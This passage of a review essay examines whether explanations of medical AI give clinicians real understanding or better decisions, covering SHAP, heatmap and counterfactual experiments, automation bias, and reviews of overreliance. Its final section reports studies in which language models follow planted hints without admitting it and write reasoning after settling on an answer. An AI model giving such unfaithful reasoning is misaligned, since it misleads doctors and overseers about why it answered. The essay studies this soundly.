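| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
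| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting outputs for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many answers were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so people had learned something, but much less than they thought. Taking the test did not lower their ratings of their own understanding. The online group's ratings fell noticeably only after they saw their results.

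The first row complicates the case against SHAP, because most of the online group's confidence came before it had seen any explanations. The group rated its understanding at 4.33 after up to five minutes with a table of unexplained predictions, and SHAP added only 0.42. Nobody took the test before seeing the SHAP explanations, so the extra 0.42 may have reflected either false confidence or a real improvement in understanding.

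The test also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because participants had to answer questions about new borrowers, while each attribution described only one borrower. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's score depends on a mistyped reading has a narrower question. But people do generalize from single cases, and the six participants who thought aloud generalized poorly. All six noticed that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that an input always moved the risk in the same direction, and when it didn't, they called the model illogical.

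*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several types of explanation and found a related pattern. People understood the content of the types they rated easiest well, but had a poor understanding of what those types left out. They found feature importance, among other types, easier to understand and detailed enough. A description of the model's architecture gave them much more information, but they found it hard to follow and not detailed enough.

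In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for nonspecialists, all the participants understood attributions intuitively. But one participant, considering a health problem, concluded that "you could target the biggest factors", as if the list of attributions showed what would improve her health. She probably found the list easy to understand because she read more into it than it contained.

### Whether explanations improve people's predictions

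Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without explanations, but Xinru Wang and Ming Yin (2021), whom Hatherley and colleagues cite for gains in understanding, compared people with and without explanations. They tested four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again and predicting what type of forest covers a piece of land. On the forest task, which participants felt they knew little about, many of the explanations did not improve understanding or provide either of the other benefits Wang and Yin looked for. Attributions did better on the rearrest task, which participants felt they knew more about.

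Explanations can therefore improve tested understanding, as their defenders claim, and the gain is not always illusory. The difference between the tasks should encourage defenders of medical explanations, since doctors know a great deal about the inputs. But laypeople's opinions about crime are very different from medical training, so the result may not carry over to a hospital.

### Explanations without content

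If simply receiving an explanation makes people feel that they understand, an empty explanation might work as well. The 1978 photocopier experiment suggested a similar effect for requests between strangers. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with software that recommends food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which received a real explanation, an empty one or none, and report that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones.

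With 30 people in three groups, even a fairly large difference between real and empty explanations could go undetected. The reported result also concerns trust rather than how well people felt they understood, so it is consistent with the critics' account but doesn't test it.

Other experiments show that people don't accept every explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people an AI's prediction and asked them to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some also received a "bogus" explanation, which was plausible but unfaithful. These people were less likely to follow the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how well they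 had seen it perform.

This second result matters more for medicine than the empty explanations do, because it supports the worry that doctors will distrust an accurate model when its explanation looks odd.

### What 39 clinicians said about three types of explanation

Most of the participants so far were students, crowd workers or other laypeople. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. Their neural network used 55 inputs to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They altered the records of five real high-risk patients slightly and showed each case with three explanations in random order:

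- An attribution listed the readings that had contributed most to the score.
- A counterfactual replaced a few measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, with values that would take the patient out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule gave conditions, such as a lactate above 1.4 and a heart rate above 92, that would keep the patient in the top 5% almost regardless of the other readings.

After each explanation, the clinicians rated whether it had increased their understanding of how the model made its predictions, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2. Attributions averaged 0.74, counterfactuals 0.55 and rules 0.52. Attributions also scored highest for trust and for how well clinicians thought they understood the explanation itself. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions.

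But the study measured understanding of the model only through clinicians' self-reports, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge may not match objective measures. It didn't test whether clinicians could predict if a patient would stay in the top 5% after a change to her heart rate in the data, although the researchers had the model and could have computed the answer. Both defenders and critics of post-hoc explanations would expect clinicians to say that the explanations helped them understand, so the ratings don't favor either side.

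Clinicians may have felt that they understood the model best after seeing whichever of the three types of explanation was least useful for predicting it. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a method covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, whereas the counterfactuals give the network's own output for an altered record.

Respondents may also have misread the numbers. In the sample attribution, one reading of the patient's oxygen supply scored 4.5, meaning that it had raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average reading had. The survey explained how to interpret each type of explanation, but a busy nurse could easily read 4.5 as percentage points, and none of the reported measures would have revealed the mistake.

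One measure did record clinicians' behavior. Before seeing any explanation, they ranked the five findings they thought best indicated the patient's high risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, an explanation changed the rank of 0.68 findings. So the explanations influenced what clinicians believed about the patient as well as about the model. The study doesn't show whether the new rankings were better.

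Brown and colleagues identify four earlier studies that compared types of explanation among clinicians, and by their account only one reported on understanding of the model. Some evaluations are very small, such as *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which tested a counterfactual tool for heart images with two medical experts. The direct evidence that people overrate how much they have learned from attributions therefore comes mainly from laypeople, and Chromik and colleagues say that physicians may reason differently.

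### Experts and readable models

Expertise probably doesn't stop people from overrating their understanding. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about tools for interpreting models. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts displayed. According to Chromik and colleagues, these professionals took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

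One of the tools was SHAP, but another was a generalized additive model, so people can evidently misread a faithful display too. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people the workings of simple models that predicted apartment prices. People who saw a readable model with few inputs were better at predicting its outputs. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

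The illusion therefore isn't peculiar to post-hoc explanations. It appears with zippers, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes it as a common result of learning from videos. Ylikoski suspects that it is common among scientists as well, partly because journals give detailed instructions for reporting data but none for presenting explanations. (He offers this as a hypothesis, not a finding.)

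Incomplete explanations don't always create an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends that scientists treat them as provisional and try to refute them. Someone who knows that her understanding is partial isn't overrating it. Keil (2010) similarly argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists succeed despite large gaps in their individual knowledge because they have learned when to defer to other experts. A doctor using a sepsis score can also defer to experts if she realizes that she needs to, but a simple explanation may make her less likely to realize it.

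When a doctor notices a gap in her understanding of a model, she can look up what she missed if the model is readable. If she has only a post-hoc list of attributions, she needs access to the black-box model itself.

Being able to run a model may not be enough for people to understand it either. Participants in Chromik's study could test the model on invented borrowers and still answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) also questions whether interactive explanations guarantee understanding, and proposes combining complementary explanations so that people are less likely to misinterpret any one of them.

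Feedback seems more promising. Most of Chromik's participants said that the procedure helped them judge their own understanding, and seeing the test results lowered the online group's ratings. A hospital introducing a system could similarly ask each doctor to predict the model's scores for eight practice patients, then show her the actual scores. The online participants answered their eight questions in just over three minutes.

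## Whether explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from wrong ones

A model's explanations could improve a doctor's decisions even if the doctor doesn't understand how the model works. Researchers have measured these decisions in dozens of experiments, but many report a single accuracy figure, which can't show whether an explanation made doctors follow the model more often when it was right, when it was wrong, or both.

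### Why more trust is not the goal

Developers often present explanations as a way to win clinicians' trust, but a doctor who trusts a model more will probably also follow its mistakes more often. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray that software has marked as clear, and miss a tumor she would have found alone. Doctors also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice because it comes from a machine, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that either mistake can harm clinical performance. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites an argument by Asan and colleagues that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

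An invented example shows why. Without explanations, doctors accept 80% of an AI's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so overruling a wrong output gives a correct decision and overruling a right one gives an error. These are the results for 100 cases in a hospital where the AI is right 85 times and in another where it is right 60 times:

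| | 85 right, no explanations | 85 right, explanations | 60 right, no explanations | 60 right, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 68 | 76.5 | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 9 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| **Correct decisions** | **77** | **82.5** | **72** | **70** |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 | 9 | 16 | 24 |

In the first hospital, explanations add 5.5 correct decisions, although doctors also accept three more of the AI's errors. In the second hospital, the same behavior costs two correct decisions. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the change in the share of correct decisions is

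$$p \times 0.10 - (1-p) \times 0.20$$

which is positive only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Doctors in both hospitals have not become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs has shrunk from 40 points to 30. They accept more outputs of both kinds, which raises their accuracy when the AI is usually right. A doctor in the first hospital who accepted every output without looking would make 85 correct decisions, more than her colleagues make with explanations. So a rise in overall accuracy is poor evidence that doctors are judging the outputs well.

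One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. In the first hospital, explanations prevent 8.5 cases of overruling a correct output but cause three more cases of accepting a wrong one. If accepting a wrong output typically means a missed cancer and overruling a correct one means an unnecessary scan, the explanations could easily do more harm than good.

The better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model only when its output is right. For estimates that are rarely exactly right, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance by comparing the model's estimate with the doctor's own. A doctor relies on the model appropriately if she moves toward its estimate when it is better than hers and doesn't when it is worse. Researchers therefore need to know what she would have decided alone.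 Otherwise, they can't distinguish a doctor whom the AI misled from one who would have made the same mistake anyway.

### Radiologists and factory workers with heatmaps

Defenders of post-hoc explanations cite *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which 113 American radiologists each had 35 minutes to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the score. Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a Siemens factory, where workers looked for defects in 200 images of electronic products.

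Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the percentage of diseased (or defective) images that people judged correctly and the percentage of healthy (or faultless) images that they judged correctly.

| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
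| Correct outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more correct outputs and overruled more wrong ones. The radiologists also followed more correct outputs, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that heatmaps help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and they quote a statement that experts overruled more of the wrong ones. That statement is false for the radiologists, who are the relevant group in a paper about medicine.

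The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points with heatmaps is still real. It also seems fairly robust, because if they kept behaving this way, heatmaps would increase the number of correct decisions wherever the AI was right in more than about 42% of cases. But heatmaps did not help them find more disease. They detected 90.4% of the diseased images with or without heatmaps, so all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on healthy images. The averages imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy images with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap.

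The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the radiologists who saw only its score. But it missed more than a quarter of the diseased images, and these radiologists caught many of them. A hospital that looked only at balanced accuracy might miss this benefit and conclude that the radiologists were making the AI's results worse.

### Models with a deliberate bias

Explanations would be most valuable if they warned clinicians when a model had learned something wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive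 pulmonary disease.

They judged two patients without any AI. For six more they saw an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed by these amounts:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
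| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

This experiment also measured how clinicians did without AI, so it shows that the biased model caused errors they would not otherwise have made. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported that most of the drop in accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of a biased model whose heatmap showed that it was responding to low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly kept relying on the model when shown such heatmaps. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on it.

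Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. They estimate a benefit of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy or may have undone more than half of the harm. Even at the upper end of that interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, where they may have been less careful than with a real patient.

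These figures compare a standard model with a biased one, not correct outputs with incorrect ones. The standard model presumably made some mistakes, and the biased model was presumably right about some patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when a hospital installs a faulty system, but it can't show how clinicians respond to an occasional error from a good one.

### Experiments on estimates and treatment choices

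Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation showed heatmaps and the parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the current one. The model was a prototype network, so it used these comparisons to calculate its estimate.

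The average error was 23.5 days without the model and 15.7 with its estimates. Explanations reduced it to 14.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which wasn't significant either. The participants did become more confident. (The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better on average by copying it.)

Individual participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterward, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, and the others tended not to, but nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it suggests that building an explanation into a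 model won't automatically make clinicians rely on the model more wisely.

Explanations sometimes persuade doctors to use good advice they would otherwise ignore. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that recommended insulin doses alone did little to improve clinicians' accuracy, but doses with reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The researchers suspect that doctors may be unwilling to follow a black box. If so, the explanations corrected underreliance, which is a benefit as long as the doses are good.

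A persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust in incorrect advice, a problem that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choice of antidepressants worse. They also cite Nagendran and colleagues (2023), who found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who call an explanation unhelpful have ignored it.

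### What recent reviews found

Results differ between experiments, so reviews are a better guide to what usually happens. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two, including Tschandl and colleagues' study of skin cancer diagnosis.

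This count ignores effect sizes, and some of the six null results may come from studies too small to detect a benefit. Jackson and colleagues also found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect AI advice. In two others, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust or their sense of understanding the AI, as good explanations should. Jackson and colleagues conclude that explanations often increase trust without necessarily making it more appropriate.

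Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of medical images. Of the 34 studies that measured decision-making, 23 reported a positive effect. But some of these studies compared explained AI with no AI, so the benefit may have come from the AI's predictions. For example, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate at diagnosing brain scans without AI, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps. Ud Din and colleagues list this among the positive effects, although the gain from adding the maps was not significant.

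Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases that it got wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

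Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment that they excluded from their main results because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numbers.

There is little evidence so far from ordinary practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 physicians in a working emergency department received an AI's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays but did not change their diagnoses. Another study, across three medical centers, reported a significant improvement. Ud Din and colleagues found almost no measurements of patient outcomes, and no study that tracked whether clinicians learned over time when to rely on the AI.

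An earlier review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), covered 68 studies of saliency maps, including many outside medicine. It describes similarly uneven results, in which the maps helped people on some images and hindered them on others.

On this evidence, a hospital shouldn't expect a post-hoc explanation to help its doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Some explanations may help, but the hospital would have to test the ones it uses.

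### Why the results differ

The researchers' choice of cases explains some of the disagreement. In the invented example, the same behavior looks beneficial when the AI is right 85 times in 100 and harmful when it is right 60 times. So the fewer AI errors a study includes, the more likely it is to find that explanations help. Reporting acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect outputs avoids this problem, because readers can then combine those rates with the AI's accuracy in their own hospital.

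Explanations probably also help more when people can check them. Senoner's factory workers had a reference image of a faultless product, so if the heatmap highlighted an empty space on a circuit board, they could see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which is what she needed help with. This would explain why only the factory workers overruled more of the wrong outputs. However, the AI was also much more accurate in the factory, and the two groups differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanations helped the workers more because they could check them.

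Clinicians can miss a wrong output even when they could check its explanation. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could have seen that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease. They may not have looked closely, or may not have known that an irrelevant highlight was a reason to doubt the prediction. They were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better.

Expertise affects how people use AI advice and explanations, but the findings are mixed. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than nonexperts to follow incorrect advice. In an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations helped people who were not experts in the task but did not significantly help the experts. Jackson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which explanations helped experts, but not nonexperts, when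 the AI was uncertain. These findings could both hold if nonexperts gain by following a good model more often, while experts gain mainly from checking doubtful cases, where nonexperts don't know what to look for.

A doctor's opinion of an explanation doesn't reliably show whether it helps her. Nicolson's participants seemed to know when explanations were helping them, but in a neurology experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, included in Jackson's review, the experts who rated the AI as more explainable performed worse.

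The type of task also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of AI assistance with or without explanations. AI raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women in a large mammography trial and helped doctors find growths during colonoscopy. It did not significantly help in the review's only trial of open-ended diagnosis. Most experiments on explanations also use images, so their results may not apply to a sepsis score, where the doctor has to weigh a list of readings instead of looking for a lesion.

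### Remedies for overreliance

Hatherley and colleagues suggest that doctors record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, which should make it harder to adopt a suggestion without thinking. But Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared this order with the reverse, and in it clinicians and AI together performed better when the AI's recommendation came first. A doctor who has recorded a wrong diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up, even when the AI's recommendation is correct. Recording a judgment for every patient also takes time.

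Other remedies give the doctor something to compare. Ud Din and colleagues describe two experiments with such remedies, the two they count as successful at reducing automation bias. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of an explanation of the AI's output, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate than when they saw a single prediction.

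Ud Din and colleagues think that examples work better than heatmaps because they make clinicians weigh alternatives, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The largest experiment in favor of examples had 118 non-expert participants. In a study with six clinicians, prototypes and named features raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, and Nicolson's prototypes brought no significant gain. Reading several past cases or two opposing arguments also takes longer than glancing at a heatmap, which matters in an emergency department.

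A simpler option is to display the AI's certainty. A review by Jackson and colleagues describes an experiment in which this improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In another experiment in the same review, Adam and colleagues found that people agreed with AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than as a description of its findings. Descriptive wording could therefore reduce overreliance, but doctors would probably also ignore more good advice.

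Training may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians who had received training in AI. Giving doctors feedback on their own results might work better, since a doctor who learns that she accepted seven of the AI's last ten mistakes has a specific reason to change. None of the studies in Jackson's review tested this kind of feedback.

Any of these remedies can also make doctors reject more correct outputs. Suppose that in the invented hospital where the AI is right 85 times in 100, a remedy makes doctors who see explanations more skeptical of every output. Their acceptance of wrong outputs falls from 60% to 40%, and their acceptance of right ones from 90% to 80%. In every 100 cases, they accept three fewer AI errors, but their correct decisions fall from 82.5 to 77, which reverses the effect of the explanations. If acceptance of right outputs fell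 only to 88%, they would still accept three fewer errors, and correct decisions would rise to 83.8. Researchers who test a remedy therefore have to measure how it affects acceptance of both right and wrong outputs.

Overreliance may also erode doctors' skills over time, which short experiments can't detect. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their hospitals began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the decline. But if doctors lose skill, they will also become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

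### Whether better decisions would show understanding

Even if heatmaps made radiologists more accurate, that would not show that the radiologists understood the model. The heatmaps might only make them look twice at part of an image, in which case a circle drawn by a colleague, or by an unrelated program that finds lesions, would help just as much.

Researchers could test whether a heatmap helps radiologists only by directing their attention. They could give one group the model's score and heatmap, and another group the same score with a circle drawn by an unrelated program. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would come from directing their attention. Researchers could also ask the radiologists to predict how the score would change if someone covered the highlighted patch. A group that became more accurate at diagnosis but not at these predictions would have gained something useful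 without functional understanding. Senoner's experiment included neither test, so it can't settle the dispute between Hatherley et al. and their critics.

There is some evidence that people can benefit from an explanation without learning whether to trust the model. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, people who were wrong at first sometimes switched to the correct answer after seeing an explanation of an incorrect AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning. The insulin explanations might similarly have worked by reminding doctors of relevant facts about the patient.

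Jabbour's experiment comes closer to testing understanding. Highlighting a bone doesn't help anyone diagnose pneumonia, so the heatmap was useful only to clinicians who realized from it that the model was using the wrong part of the image and gave its prediction less weight. Few seem to have done this, perhaps because they misunderstood the heatmaps or hardly looked at them. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

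A radiologist who finds a lesion where the heatmap points has good reason to believe the diagnosis, because she can see the lesion for herself. If she sees nothing unusual there, the heatmap gives her no additional reason to believe the diagnosis.

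## Language models that explain themselves and methods that examine a model's internals

Heatmaps and lists of attributions come from a second method run alongside the model. Two newer kinds of explanation could be more direct. A language model, which produces text by predicting one word after another, can suggest a diagnosis and write out its reasoning. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the computation inside a network instead of approximating its outputs. If either kind of explanation describes what produced an output, the charge of ersatz understanding doesn't apply to it.

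### Why fluent reasoning may not be the model's reason

When a language model explains itself, there is no surrogate h, because the same network writes both the diagnosis and the reasoning, but this doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. The network learned from many texts that pair diagnoses with textbook reasons, so it can write good reasons for a diagnosis regardless of how it reached that diagnosis. Suppose a referral letter says "probable gallstones" and the notes mention pain after fatty meals. A model might answer "gallstones" because of the letter and then write a convincing paragraph about the pain. Every sentence would be true, but the doctor would have a normative reason for the diagnosis, not the motivating one.

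A language model's written reasoning can produce its answer only if the reasoning comes first, as in a chain of thought, where each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Even then, the network may have determined the answer before it wrote the first word. Readers can't tell from the text whether this happened, so researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the stated reasons account for the effect on the answer.

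### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In one test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their rates of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

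It also matters which text the doctor sees. In a keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A product that hides the chain of thought and displays only the answer's explanation would therefore leave out most of these admissions. (The figures depend on the method of counting. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that spanned almost 13 points.)

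In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without hints, on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. With a hint to a wrong answer, they chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases and the other two almost never did, but Claude still followed 80% of the wrong hints.

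These hints were blunt, such as "The correct answer is option B", and Afolabi and colleagues concede that a model trained to follow instructions might be expected to comply. Still, a doctor who types "I think this is gallstones, do you agree?" may get an answer that repeats her suspicion and gives a page of reasons without mentioning that she suggested it. If she counts this as an independent second opinion, she will become more confident without having learned anything. She can guard against this by asking again in a new conversation without stating her suspicion.

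Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on ordinary test questions. The paper treats it as a warning sign when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

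Researchers can also delete the evidence a model says it used to see whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions. Removing a named concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical literature, did no better than average on this test.

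These low percentages don't show that the model ignored the evidence, because a model can use a finding and still give the same answer without it. In invented model C, the risk is 0.7 if at least one of the two findings is present, so removing the high lactate doesn't change the risk even though the model uses lactate. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer.

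Surprisingly, the cited concepts in Bolla's study mattered less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalize them afterward. Another possible explanation is that a model is probably right most often when many clues agree, so no single deletion matters, while an unsure model changes its answer easily. Consistent with this, deletions had more effect on harder questions and less where the model gave the same answer every time. The score may therefore measure a model's uncertainty as much as its faithfulness.

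Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions improved answers at a higher rate than they harmed them, but the two rates come from groups of very unequal size. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers that a deletion could improve, and its overall accuracy fell by two points.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a fairer test, because it compares each concept's effect on a model's answers with the importance the model's explanations give it. A concept with little effect counts against an explanation only if the explanation treats it as important. Of the models tested, all now old, GPT-3.5 scored highest on medical questions, with a moderate 0.50 and a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77.

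A doctor can check a model's explanation by asking the same question twice. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, the models usually repeated their answer, but the lists of concepts they cited overlapped by less than 15%. Some of the difference may be in wording, since the full text of the reasoning was much more similar. But if the reasons really change while the diagnosis stays the same, the doctor shouldn't treat either list as the reason for the diagnosis.

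### When the written reasoning does some of the work

There is good evidence that models sometimes need their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS answering multiple-choice questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: using a trained probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity), cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and having another language model judge which answer the text so far pointed to.

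On questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer, so most of the reasoning was written after the models had settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved as the text grew, so the models seem to have worked out the answer as they wrote. The contrast was very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the mismatch between the text and the probe was still about half as large on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift.

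None of these were clinical cases. If the pattern holds in medicine, a model's stated reasoning would tend to be for show in textbook cases and informative in difficult ones, where a doctor wants that information. But she can't easily tell which kind she is reading, because a case that is difficult for her may be simple recall for the model.

Written reasoning that has no influence on a model's answer can still explain that answer correctly. For example, a model might settle on a diagnosis immediately because of two findings and then write a paragraph that names them. Conversely, a model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer, yet that chain of thought can omit a hint that influenced the answer.

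### What a clinician can judge by reading

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online health forum. The laypeople rated all three about equally well, while the physicians saw clear differences. The physicians were judging accuracy, completeness and logical consistency, so they could recognize a bad argument but couldn't tell whether the reasoning a model gave had actually produced its answer.

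A good argument gives a doctor a reason to accept a diagnosis that doesn't depend on how the model reached it. If the model's text includes the claim that a patient's lactate is 4.1 and has doubled since the morning, she can check the record and assess the inference as she would a colleague's.

Checking a language model's reasoning may take a physician as much thought as making the diagnosis unaided. Sánchez offers this as a possible explanation for a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on complex written cases, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without. In another trial he reviews, a language model's wrong advice misled physicians who had training in AI. Neither trial separated the effects of the written reasoning and the suggested diagnosis, so they can't show whether the reasoning made the physicians more or less critical.

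### How researchers trace a diagnosis inside a model

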